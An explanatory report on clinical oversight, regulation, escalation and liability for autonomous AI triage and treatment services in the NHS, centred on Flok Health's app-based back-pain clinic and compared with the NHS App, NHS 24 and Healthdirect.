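# Clinical oversight, escalation and consent in AI-delivered same-day patient assessment

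## What happens in an AI-delivered same-day assessment

In an AI-delivered assessment, software rather than a clinician questions the patient and produces the advice or the next step. Ordinarily, a patient describes a new complaint to a receptionist, nurse or doctor, who judges how urgent it is and who should deal with it, a process called triage. Computers have supported triage for decades, mostly by prompting a human call handler. Software that gives its decision directly to the patient, often on the day they ask for help, is newer in the United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS). A system is autonomous when its decision reaches the patient without a clinician checking it first.

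The NHS service that goes furthest in this direction is a physiotherapy clinic for back pain that runs inside a smartphone app. It is run by Flok Health, a Cambridge company that Finn Stevenson and Ric da Silva founded in 2022. Flok is both the manufacturer, which makes the software, and the provider, which delivers the care, while an NHS body pays for it as commissioner. Much of the public detail comes from Flok or from partners reprinting its text. NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, published an account of the first pilots that matches Health Innovation South East Scotland's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* almost word for word, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

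### One patient's path through Flok's clinic

A 45-year-old woman in Cambridgeshire whose lower back has ached for three weeks, with pain now running down her left leg, could refer herself to Flok or be referred by a clinician such as her family doctor (GP). If she is already on the physiotherapy waiting list, the local trust can move her across. The contract in Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust's *Flok Health AI MSK Clinic* (2025) covers patients from all three sources ("MSK" means musculoskeletal, relating to muscles, bones and joints). Around Edinburgh, according to Health Innovation South East Scotland's *AI Physio Pathway*, office staff in GP practices also picked out suitable patients and gave them a link, and practices put up posters. The *Low Back Pain self-referral form* from Guy's and St Thomas' (GSTT), a large London trust, offers patients the digital clinic on its first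 page. They can carry on with the form if the clinic does not suit them or they would rather see a physiotherapist face to face.

According to Flok Health's *Patient Information* (2025), the software is for non-specific low back pain, meaning pain that clinicians cannot attribute to a particular cause such as a fracture or an infection. The patient may also have sciatica, pain that travels along the nerve from the lower back into the leg, but on one side only. The woman in the example qualifies, but she would not if she had pain down both legs. Flok Health's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) also require her to be an adult. She needs a smartphone or tablet, a reasonable internet connection and enough English, the app's only language.

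The patient immediately receives an invitation to an automated video assessment. Gould, reporting for the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, describes this as an appointment with a "digital doctor" that checks whether digital treatment suits the patient. She answers questions about her symptoms and tries some movements, partly so that the software can check for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that suggest a serious condition and call for prompt human assessment. The software then accepts her for treatment that day or sends her to another service, such as her GP or NHS 111, the national advice line for urgent problems. If it cannot decide with enough confidence, one of Flok's own doctors or physiotherapists speaks to her by phone or video.

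In 2023 Flok ran three-month pilots at four organisations, in which more than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain referred themselves. Health Innovation South East Scotland reports that in Lothian the software accepted 92% of patients for treatment straight away and sent 5% elsewhere. The remaining 3% spoke to a Flok clinician, who cleared all but one for the app and sent that one to urgent care. Stevenson gave Gould a lower figure, 1.5%, for patients who get a call from a clinician, probably because he was counting a different group. The pilot patients were all employed health workers, and a GP practice's patients may well be sicker overall.

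If the software accepts her, treatment can begin the same day. In Sylhet Mirror's *There's an AI physio seeing patients in the UK* (2025), a reporter tried the app and met "Kirsty", who asked about his pain while he tapped multiple-choice answers. Kirsty is a real physiotherapist on film, and the app joins recorded clips into what looks like one continuous call. Sessions last about half an hour and take place once a week. In the 2023 pilots, Flok initially prescribed six sessions to most patients. Besides exercise, the course includes coaching to change habits, education, and mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, a talking treatment that trains people to notice pain and worry without reacting to them (Smith-Garrett, *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic*, 2026). The woman reports her progress each week, and the programme changes with her answers.

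She can also reach a person. According to Flok Health's app listing, a patient who has finished the first assessment can email the clinical team, ask for a telephone appointment or leave a voice note. Flok also told the BBC, in *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment*, that confusing or alarming answers trigger an alert to a physiotherapist, who calls the patient. Passing a patient from the software to a human in this way is called an escalation.

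When the course ends, or her back improves, the software discharges her or advises her on what to do next. In the pilots, patients then kept access to further sessions for several months to help prevent a relapse. Flok records the interactions and outcomes in her electronic health record (Digital Health, *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions*, 2026), where her GP can read them. According to the company, no clinician takes part between referral and discharge for more than 98% of patients.

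### How the software picks the next question

A clinical decision engine determines the next step, and a video system finds the clips for that step and plays them seamlessly. At the end of each clip, the patient chooses from a list of answers, and the engine uses that answer and all the earlier ones to determine what comes next. Under a hypothetical rule, if the patient reports that last week's exercise made the pain worse and that the pain lasted into the next morning, the system shows an easier version of the exercise and asks again next time.

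Flok's engineers write such rules in their own programming language, built only to describe clinical reasoning. In BizAge's *Our big idea*, an interview from June 2024, Stevenson explained that existing languages did not handle this kind of decision well and that he wanted no unwarranted variation in the reasoning. He puts the number of possible treatment combinations at over a billion. Thirty yes-or-no choices in a row are enough to give about 1.07 billion combinations (2^30), so the figure shows that the tree has many branches but is very little evidence of how good any branch is.

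A chatbot built on a large language model, by contrast, composes each reply afresh. It is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The patient can type anything, in any order, and the model will usually interpret it, even if no designer foresaw the complaint. But it can also state falsehoods fluently (known as hallucination), and it may give two patients with the same complaint different answers because they worded it differently.

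The Sylhet Mirror article draws the conclusion that Flok's engine carries no risk of hallucination, since it does not predict words. That seems right as far as it goes. A rule-based engine has other ways of going wrong, though, and they are quieter:

- The list of answers may lack the one that fits. The patient picks the nearest, and the engine proceeds as if it were true.
- A rule may be mistaken. The engine then applies the mistake to every patient who reaches that branch, with perfect consistency.
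- The patient may misread a question, or bend less far than she thinks she did. A physiotherapist in the room would probably notice. In Flok's description of the device, what determines the next clip is the patient's own answers.

Flok Health's terms make patients solely responsible for the accuracy of what they enter. This may affect the company's legal position, but it does not help a patient who has misunderstood the word "numbness".

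The difference also affects testing. A rule-based engine should reach the same decision whenever it gets the same answers, and a reviewer can trace how each answer led to that decision. Flok makes use of this by generating several thousand synthetic patients every night and running them through the clinic to look for unexpected behaviour. This tests less than the large clinical audit to which Health Innovation South East Scotland compares it, because an audit looks at what happened to real people. A synthetic patient has only the symptoms its programmers thought to include and cannot return a week later with something they missed. The nightly run is therefore a good check that the software still follows its rules, but a poor check of whether the rules are right. A language model needs even more testing, with each case put to it many times in many wordings, and a correction for one wording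 may not work for another.

Some products mix the two methods. For instance, a language model may summarise what the patient said while fixed rules or a clinician make the decision. A commissioner therefore has to ask how each part works, because a product that "uses AI" may use it for only some of them.

### What the software decides

For anyone responsible for such a service, how much the provider lets the software decide matters more than the method. Current services fall roughly into three kinds.

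Some systems only gather information for a clinician. X-on Health, a British supplier to GP practices, sells a "Workflow Agent" that takes down the patient's account and summarises it for staff. In its *Key Workflow Agent information*, the company rules out using the agent for diagnosis, treatment advice or triage decisions, warns that the AI may get a summary wrong, and requires the user to review every summary before making a clinical decision. This safeguard depends on careful reading, and people who review many tidy summaries in a row do not always read carefully.

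Others direct the patient to a service. The triage tool in the NHS App, the health service's smartphone app for England, adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers and then recommends a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an accident and emergency department (A&E), a community service or self-care. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, it can instead just give clinicians the information they need to set priorities, as X-on's tool does. A human usually still sees the patients it directs, unless it advised them to stay at home.

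Flok's software both assesses and treats patients. *Flok Health's AI technology breaks the mould* (McMillan, 2025) reports that it was the first AI system in the UK or Europe to be certified under European device rules to run a whole pathway, from diagnostic triage to treatment, without human intervention. If the software wrongly accepts a patient, there is no pharmacist or GP later in the pathway to catch the error. It could still be caught at the next weekly session, by the patient sensing that something is wrong, or by any checks the provider runs in the background.

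### Two ways of being wrong

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, and over-triage means rating her as more urgent. Sensitivity is the percentage of serious cases that a system flags, which measures how often it avoids under-triage. Specificity is the percentage of non-serious cases that it leaves unflagged, which measures how often it avoids over-triage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with back pain use an app and that 10 of them have a serious condition.

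| | App flags the patient | App does not flag the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Serious condition (10 people) | 9 | 1 |
| No serious condition (990 people) | 99 | 891 |

Sensitivity is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is 891 out of 990, also 90%. The app has under-triaged one person and over-triaged 99. Clinicians had to see all 108 people it flagged to find the 9 who were seriously ill, about one in twelve. The designers could make the app more cautious so that it catches the tenth case. If specificity then fell to 80%, the app would flag 198 people without a serious condition instead of 99, and the service would need the staff to see them.

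The Lothian percentages given earlier yield neither measure, because calculating sensitivity requires knowing who was truly ill. Flok followed up the patients it had sent to other services, partly to check its triage, and this shows whether they needed to be sent elsewhere. Any missed cases would have been mostly among the 92% it accepted, and Flok would hear of those only if the patient got worse and reported it, or if another clinician got in touch. Flok says that no red flags were missed as far as it is aware, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

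### Why health services want it, and how far it has spread

Back pain is very common, and most people with it do not need a scan, an operation or hands-on treatment. About one British adult in six seeks care for it each year. In England, more than 390,000 people were waiting for musculoskeletal treatment by mid-2026, up from nearly 350,000 in September 2024, according to TNW's *Flok Health raises $12.5M to scale an AI physiotherapist* (2026). Waits in Cambridgeshire were about 18 weeks when Flok arrived there, according to *First NHS AI-run physio clinic in England halves back-pain waiting list*, a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer. These delays are harmful because pain becomes harder to treat the longer it lasts. *Flok Health*, a profile by DigitalHealth.London, a programme that helps health companies find NHS customers, attributes the queues to care that needs one clinician for every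 patient.

Staffing is also a factor, and the shortage is partly due to a lack of money. Ash James of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy told the BBC that demand is high but the NHS has frozen recruitment in many areas. A freeze makes software that costs little per extra patient attractive to managers, even if a physiotherapist would do the job better. Stevenson claims that a full automated course costs significantly less than a single conventional appointment. James welcomed the technology on conditions including that physiotherapists help develop it and that humans oversee it.

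In general practice, the bottleneck is the morning phone queue. Many practices release the day's appointments when the phones open, so patients all ring at once in what the NHS calls the 8am rush. The NHS App tool is meant to take some of them out of the queue, for example by sending them to a pharmacy or letting staff rank requests by need instead of call order. After a trial at one practice in Sussex, NHS England announced in July 2026 that the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that health leaders question the evidence behind the tool. Patients can still contact their practice as before.

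Flok has moved from trials to contracts. After staff pilots in 2023, it opened to patients in Lothian in July 2024, and by January 2025 people registered at any of the area's 126 GP practices could refer themselves, according to McMillan (2025), in *In a UK-first, NHS Lothian links up with Flok Health*. The trial stopped taking new patients on 7 March 2025, as planned, and NHS Lothian's *Musculoskeletal Physiotherapy* page lists it as closed. Cambridgeshire and Peterborough had started using the service in February 2025. By February 2026 it was running in 11 NHS areas, including South Yorkshire, Northamptonshire, Airedale and three London boroughs, according to Digital Health. It was still in 11 areas in June, when Flok raised $12.5 million and announced clinics for hip pain, knee pain and women's pelvic health, all due in 2026.

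The 2.4 million patients usually cited for the expansion appear to be the people who could use the service if they had back pain. DigitalHealth.London put the number under treatment in the thousands, whereas TNW wrote that Flok has put its product "in front of millions of real patients".

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, lists Flok in its *Information for the public* as one of five digital tools for low back pain that are available to people taking part in a research study. Tools in a separate group, including the self-management app selfBACK, can be used once they have the right approvals, while the NHS collects more evidence on them. Neither Digital Health nor TNW describes Flok's 11 areas as research sites.

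## Approvals, limits and responsibilities before the first patient

No single body licenses an AI clinic in the United Kingdom. An independent auditor checks the software as a medical device, and a care regulator registers the company that treats the patients. The NHS also expects the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to show how they control its risks. A commissioner has to know what each check covers. Flok's device certificate, for example, does not show that a GP surgery in Peterborough can see the patients the software turns away. All the checks start from a statement that the manufacturer writes.

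### The intended use

The intended use statement sets out which condition the software is for, which patients may use it and which decisions it may make. Auditors look for evidence that the software is safe for that specific use, so results from adults with lower back pain do not carry over to teenagers or to knee pain.

Flok's limits on who may use its clinic, such as adults only and sciatica on one side only, show roughly what such a statement contains. Within those limits, the software may accept a patient, choose her exercises and discharge her. If she mentions a sore hip in the third session, that falls outside the limits. A provider should also decide whether to set an upper age limit, since new back pain is more often due to a fracture or cancer in older people.

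Pain is non-specific if it has no particular cause. Establishing that requires considering fractures, infections and tumours first, so the software has to make a diagnostic judgement just to decide whether a patient falls within its limits. In a physiotherapy department, a clinician does this. In Flok's clinic, the software applies its own exclusions using only patients' answers, though around Edinburgh GP office staff also did some of the sorting. A commissioner should therefore ask who applies each exclusion, and from what information.

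A device's intended use can also expand. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and the regulator test real products together to find where the rules fit badly. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how new functions, links to other systems and everyday use can change a device's scope and class. One of the products was TORTUS, a language-model tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes, which its maker has declared to be in the lowest class.

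According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate voice tools as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. If an update makes the same tool suggest a diagnosis, it may need an outside audit. The contract should require the manufacturer to announce any such update before it goes live.

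### What a device class allows

Software that diagnoses or treats patients is legally a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 both sort devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For a Class I device, the manufacturer itself usually declares that the device meets the requirements, and then registers it. For Class IIa and above, an independent body (a notified body in the EU, an approved body in the UK) must also agree. Its auditors examine how the company designs, tests and corrects its software, review the clinical evidence for the intended use, and return for regular inspections.

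Flok's technology moved from Class I to Class IIa in 2025, according to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025). The new certificate allows the software to make diagnostic decisions, and so to run the whole pathway alone. Great Britain still accepts devices certified under EU rules, so Flok did not need a separate British audit. McMillan gives the same account with the same quotations from Stevenson, and both reports evidently rest on the company's announcement.

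Stevenson overstated what the certificate shows by presenting it as proof that the service had met "the highest standard for safety and clinical performance". Class IIa is the second lowest of four classes, and the auditors judge whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's claims, not how the product compares with a good physiotherapist.

The class also depends on how the manufacturer words the intended use. Under the EU rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or permanent harm. Some back-pain patients have a condition that leaves them permanently incontinent if treatment comes late, so a literal reading of the rules suggests Class III. Flok's software is probably in Class IIa because its intended use excludes those patients, and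 ordinary back pain is rarely dangerous. But the software itself screens them out, and most of the danger is in that step, so anyone relying on the certificate should ask how the auditors assessed it.

Flok's pilots in Lothian and Cambridgeshire took place before the October 2025 announcement, so their results probably describe the Class I version. According to Digital Health, the new clearance is what allowed diagnostic decisions, yet the software in Lothian was already accepting most patients straight away. Neither article explains what human step, if any, the earlier version relied on. A commissioner who is shown pilot results should ask which version produced them, and what Flok's clinicians did then that they no longer do.

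The certificate does not cover other parts of the body, and Digital Health reports that hip, knee, shoulder and pelvic conditions need further clearances. A commissioner who is offered one of the new clinics that Flok announced for 2026 should therefore ask for a certificate that names the condition. Whether the NHS should pay for the service is a separate question for NICE and the commissioner.

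Class I products need even closer reading, because nobody outside the company has checked them. HTN reports that a national commission on AI regulation thinks manufacturers have placed many AI products in Class I themselves, leaving the risks and benefits poorly understood. If a Class I product questions patients and tells them where to go, the buyer should ask why its maker thinks this isn't diagnosis.

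### Registering the provider

In England, an organisation that carries out certain kinds of care must register with the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The CQC looks at who runs the organisation and how it recruits staff, handles complaints and responds to incidents, but it does not test the software. It can inspect a service, impose conditions on it or close it.

McMillan describes Flok as the only digital physiotherapy service approved under UK regulations, and names the CQC and the MHRA. But a notified body assesses Class IIa devices, while the MHRA registers devices and polices the market. Physiotherapy on its own generally does not require CQC registration, so the fact that other digital services are not registered is weak evidence about their quality. A commissioner can check the CQC's public register to see whether the registered company is the one in the contract and which activities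 it may carry out. The register also shows whether inspectors have visited, which matters because a service is registered before its first inspection, sometimes long before.

The CQC's usual questions about rotas, training and supervision do not fit an autonomous clinic well. Flok reports that its clinicians take part in the care of fewer than 2% of patients. For the rest, the closest equivalent to staff records is the software's safety documentation.

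Responsibility for registration also depends on the arrangement. If an NHS trust runs the software as part of its own clinic, the trust is the provider and needs to check that its existing registration covers the work. The CQC regulates only in England, so a service such as the one in Lothian comes under Scottish arrangements.

### The safety standards and a hazard log

Two NHS standards cover the risks of health software in use. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England treats both as mandatory in England. The long-standing versions date from 2018 and NHS England has had both under review, so a contract should name the version that applies and require the parties to move to its successor.

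Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing this kind of risk. The officer oversees the hazard log, which records the ways the system could harm patients, the control for each and who is responsible for it. The officer also approves a safety case, a report giving the argument and evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

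No outside body has to approve these documents, and the officer usually works for the organisation whose product or service is being assessed. NHS buyers ask for the documents through a national procurement checklist, but a ticked box shows only that they exist, so someone with clinical knowledge has to read them.

The invented entry below concerns cauda equina syndrome, a rare emergency in which compression of the nerves at the base of the spine can cause paralysis and incontinence. The ratings follow the NHS scheme, which combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are acceptable, 3 is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and 4 and 5 require action.

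| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives exercises to a patient who has cauda equina syndrome |
| Possible causes | She misunderstands a question about numbness; her symptoms begin after the assessment; a rule in the software is wrong |
| Harm | Late surgery, with permanent incontinence or paralysis |
| Rating before controls | Severity major, likelihood medium: 3 |
| Control A | Every session opens with plain questions about bladder, bowel, numbness between the legs and pain in both legs. "Yes" or "not sure" stops the exercises and directs her to emergency care. Owner: the manufacturer's clinical lead |
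| Control B | A clinician phones any patient who abandons those questions halfway. Owner: the provider's lead physiotherapist |
| Control C | Local emergency departments know the service and what its referrals mean. Owner: the NHS trust's clinical safety officer |
| Rating after controls | Severity major, likelihood very low: 2 |

The controls reduce the likelihood of paralysis but not its severity. Major harm scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low, so the team has to justify "very low" to reach a 2. That is hard for a rare condition, because a service may have treated a few thousand people without a single case. Better evidence would come from a test in which patients of varied ages and reading ability answer the questions while a physiotherapist checks what they understood.

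The entry lists a wrong rule as a possible cause but has no control that would catch one. Repeating the questions every week deals with symptoms that begin late, and plain wording reduces misunderstanding, but neither would reveal a wrong rule, and nor would Flok's nightly run of synthetic patients. An independent clinician who reviewed the rules against real cases might catch the error. A competent safety officer would refuse to accept the rating of 2 until the log included such a review and named the person who would do it.

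There are two standards because a manufacturer cannot know every place its product will be used. Flok is both manufacturer and provider, so it has duties under both. The trust that sends it patients also creates hazards. For example, the trust might move a woman from its physiotherapy waiting list to the app, and the app's assessment might be that she needs a physiotherapist after all. If she then rejoins the list at the back, she loses months. Only the trust can prevent that, so it should own that entry in the hazard log. All the parties should reopen their logs after an incident, a significant update or a move to a new area.

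### Who answers when a patient comes to harm

If the hazard in the table happens and a patient loses bladder control after weeks of exercises, she cannot sue the software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. She would have to claim against a person or an organisation, and general principles of English law suggest that liability would be divided as follows.

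| Party | What it controls | What it would probably answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Questions, rules, updates, instructions | A defect in the software, or silence about a known fault |
| Provider | Admission of patients, clinical cover, response to alerts | Careless care, including careless reliance on the software |
| Commissioner | Choice of provider, contract, local handovers | Its own failures in choosing, monitoring or handing over |
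| Clinician | The calls and reviews that he or she carries out | His or her own judgement in them |

Much of the law here is untested. In an ordinary negligence claim, a court asks what a responsible body of clinicians would have done, but it is unclear whether software should meet the standard of a physiotherapist, a good app or something else. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but lawyers disagree on whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. Mondaq also lists insurance policies that do not mention AI among the uncertainties. Before launch, a commissioner should get written confirmation from the insurer that the policy covers decisions no clinician has seen.

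Opinion on liability is as unsettled as the law. The MHRA (2026) summary of 761 responses to a call for evidence shows that respondents were divided over whether liability should fall on the professional who uses the AI, the provider that deploys it or the manufacturer. In every group of respondents, between 77% and 88% said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq. Placing liability on the professional makes some sense when a doctor consults a tool and then decides, but most patients in Flok's clinic never meet a professional who could be held liable.

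Flok is both the manufacturer and the provider, which makes things simpler for the patient because the two cannot blame each other. It also means no separate provider has scrutinised the manufacturer's work, so the commissioner has more reason to do so. Flok's terms make patients responsible for their answers, but this would not remove the company's liability, because English law does not allow a business to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The company could still argue that a patient's wrong answers contributed to the harm.

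Shared responsibility is the remedy most often proposed. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, the body that investigates safety failures in England's health service, welcomes the idea and adds that lines of accountability must be clear. Clear accountability matters because an injured patient needs one organisation that must respond to her. The contract is the best place to settle this. It should name who tells the patient, who investigates and who pays first while the parties argue, and give someone on the NHS side the power to switch the service off the same day.

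### The National Commission, and what has yet to become law

These figures come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as his deputy. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

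HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 65% wanted more monitoring of products after launch, and 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient. Anyone could respond, so these figures measure the views of people who chose to do so, not how often the rules fail. The MHRA presented its summary as a description of views rather than an assessment of the system.

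Respondents who were dissatisfied with the rules also wanted different things. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the response from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, reports that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the current rules restrict innovation. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul, while most respondents in the professional, provider and industry groups preferred reform. There was strong agreement that AI should support clinicians and not carry full responsibility for clinical decisions, but Flok's certificate already allows the software to decide alone.

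The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most relevant to services like Flok's is staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model starts under close supervision and tight limits, and gets wider permission if it performs safely on real patients. Flok also expanded in stages, from NHS staff to one Scottish health board and then to 11 areas, but the company and its customers chose those steps. Under staged authorisation, the regulator would set the conditions, and a product that performed badly would not move up.

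The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a product's working life. One-off approval suits a device that stays the same, but AI products change with updates and may perform differently in a new clinic or population. For updates, it recommends predetermined change control plans, which the US regulator already uses. The manufacturer sets out which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what limits apply. Once the regulator approves the plan, changes within it need no fresh approval. For a clinic like Flok's, a clearer version of an exercise film might fall within such a plan, but treating sciatica in both legs should not.

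Other recommendations cover fines for manufacturers that break the rules, a searchable public record of safety problems with each device, and contracts that divide duties between manufacturer and provider. HTN quotes the Commission's aim that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the new approach, if enacted, will give organisations that adopt AI more work collecting performance data and acting on it. A commissioner should allow for that work, because monitoring may take up some of the clinician time that the service saves.

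On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44. Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that the response introduces no immediate legal changes. The dated steps are these:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | The MHRA selects the first companies for the third phase of AI Airlock |
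| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| By spring 2027 | Consultation on which software counts as a device and in which class; roadmap for all 44 recommendations |
| After the consultation | Secondary legislation to change the definitions and classes |

The third phase of AI Airlock focuses on monitoring devices after launch, and the scheme will receive three more years of funding, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Taking part helps test methods and inform later guidance, but it should not reassure a buyer the way a certificate would.

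The consultation on classes could matter most for triage tools. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA will consider a product's functions, design and setting as well as its maker's stated purpose. That would make it harder to keep a product in Class I through careful wording. The consultation will also consider removing some software from device law. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that changes to the definitions and classes would follow through secondary legislation, which ministers make using powers under an existing Act.

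According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the Health Bill would allow a larger change: a licensing regime in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. Later regulations would set out the detail. The government has also promised a working group on liability that includes the MHRA, the CQC and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS. The health department will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on redress for patients, but there is no new right to compensation yet.

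The dates may slip. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* described the UK government's programme to reform the 2002 device regulations, using an approach the government had outlined in June 2022. More than four years later, the main questions of definition and classification are going out to consultation. A service that launches in the meantime will be under the existing rules, but its commissioner can write the expected requirements into the contract, especially regular performance reports and notice of changes.

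### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The EU has gone further by adding an AI law to its device law. The AI Act applies to products sold on the EU market wherever their makers are based, so a British manufacturer that sells there must comply. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's assessment, which includes those in Class IIa and above. A self-declared Class I device is generally not high-risk under this rule, but the Act separately lists AI for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

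The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical records and build in automatic logs. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. These rules do not require a clinician to approve each decision, so an autonomous clinic could in principle comply if trained people monitored it and could intervene. Organisations that use such a system must follow the manufacturer's instructions, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee it. In the UK, the nearest equivalents are spread across device law, the NHS safety standards and individual contracts.

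These duties are not yet in force. An amending law moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The EU's device rules apply in the meantime, including those under which Flok obtained its certificate.

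The EU's AI Act may not cover Flok's engine, although Flok markets the product as the first autonomous AI of its kind. The Act's definition of AI aims to leave out software that only follows rules written by people, and Flok's engineers write the engine's rules by hand. The product would still be a Class IIa device. It is also unclear whether the Act covers products that are only partly rule-based. Arnold & Porter reports that MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body, raised this uncertainty in response to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI. A buyer in an EU country should ask the manufacturer to state in writing which parts of the product it counts as AI under the Act, and why.

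## How clinicians supervise the AI's decisions

Two services can hold the same certificates and still differ widely in how closely clinicians supervise the software. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, ranks clinical AI on four levels of autonomy. At Level 1 the software assists a clinician who makes every decision, and at Level 4 it acts alone under an agreed protocol. Most products on sale are at Levels 1 and 2, though PHTI argues that the full value of clinical AI depends on reaching Levels 3 and 4. Before choosing a level, a provider needs to know which mistakes its clinicians could still catch, how soon they could catch them, and how many hours of their time this would take.

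### A clinician decides with the AI's help

Nurses answer calls to Healthdirect, Australia's government-funded health line. The nurse first checks for a life-threatening emergency, then asks about symptoms, medical history and risk factors. Software from the European company Infermedica weighs possible conditions by probability and recommends how urgently the caller should get care. According to Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect’s triage service statement*, a second program matches that recommendation to services that are open, accessible and suitable. For example, some virtual emergency departments take only certain ages and conditions.

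The nurse can catch mistakes that would not show in a written record, and she can do so before the caller acts on the advice. She may notice that a man who says he is fine cannot finish a sentence without taking a breath, or she may ask something the software left out. This takes a clinician's time on every call. Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* (2026) reports a workforce of over 750 nurses and more than 1.4 million calls a year.

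Healthdirect also reports that its nurses agree with the AI in 83% of cases. If that held for every call, they would disagree with it about 238,000 times a year, and the figure does not show whether the nurses or the AI were right. The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds* reports that Healthdirect and Infermedica ran the evaluation, and that a nurse also made every triage decision in it. Unless the nurses decided before they saw the AI's recommendation, some of the agreement may come from nurses deferring to it.

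The same engine also runs Healthdirect's online Symptom Checker, which gives advice without a nurse. Nurses on the phone line may have been correcting the engine's mistakes, so a good record there does not show that the website is safe. A newer version works inside ChatGPT. According to Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*, it asks Infermedica's triage questions first and offers a conversation with a nurse.

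Scotland's urgent care line, NHS 24, relies less on clinicians. Many of the people who answer its roughly two million calls a year are trained call handlers, not nurses. Since NHS 24 (2025) introduced new clinical support systems in October 2025, these call handlers have used a reasoning engine from the publisher Elsevier that covers about 300 symptom categories. A contract notice on Find a Tender, the UK's public procurement site, describes the entire 111 service as designed around this kind of tool.

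A call handler can notice that a caller is confused or has misunderstood a question, but is much less likely to notice that the engine's recommendation is medically wrong. NHS 24 therefore does much of the clinical checking in advance. Before launch, its staff compared the engine's outputs with clinicians' answers on the same pathways, its chief information officer, Ann-Marie Gallacher, told Malone and Evans in *How NHS 24 and Elsevier are turning uncertainty into confident, clinically safe*. The article, which is on Elsevier's own site, gives no figure for how often the two agreed. Gallacher also said that callers no longer wait for a clinical assessment when the engine's answer is safe. NHS 24 and Elsevier are now discussing whether patients could use the engine online, without a call handler listening.

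### A clinician reviews each decision before the patient gets it

In review before advice, the AI questions the patient alone, and a clinician checks its decision before the patient receives or acts on it. The NHS App triage trial may work this way. UKNIP, a news site, reported that clinicians would review all the AI's advice during the trial and could override it. NHS Digital also promised clinical review in *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion*. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an independent evaluation by Oxford University and RAND Europe, states that final decisions in AI-supported triage remain subject to human review. But NHS England's announcement describes the tool as directing patients to services and does not mention a check on each decision.

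None of these accounts specifies when the clinician steps in. If the app immediately tells a man with chest discomfort to go to a pharmacy, and a clinician overrules that advice an hour later, the man may already have bought indigestion tablets and gone home. That review is retrospective, whatever the protocol calls it. Commissioners should ask for timestamps on every case showing when the patient saw the advice and when a clinician approved it.

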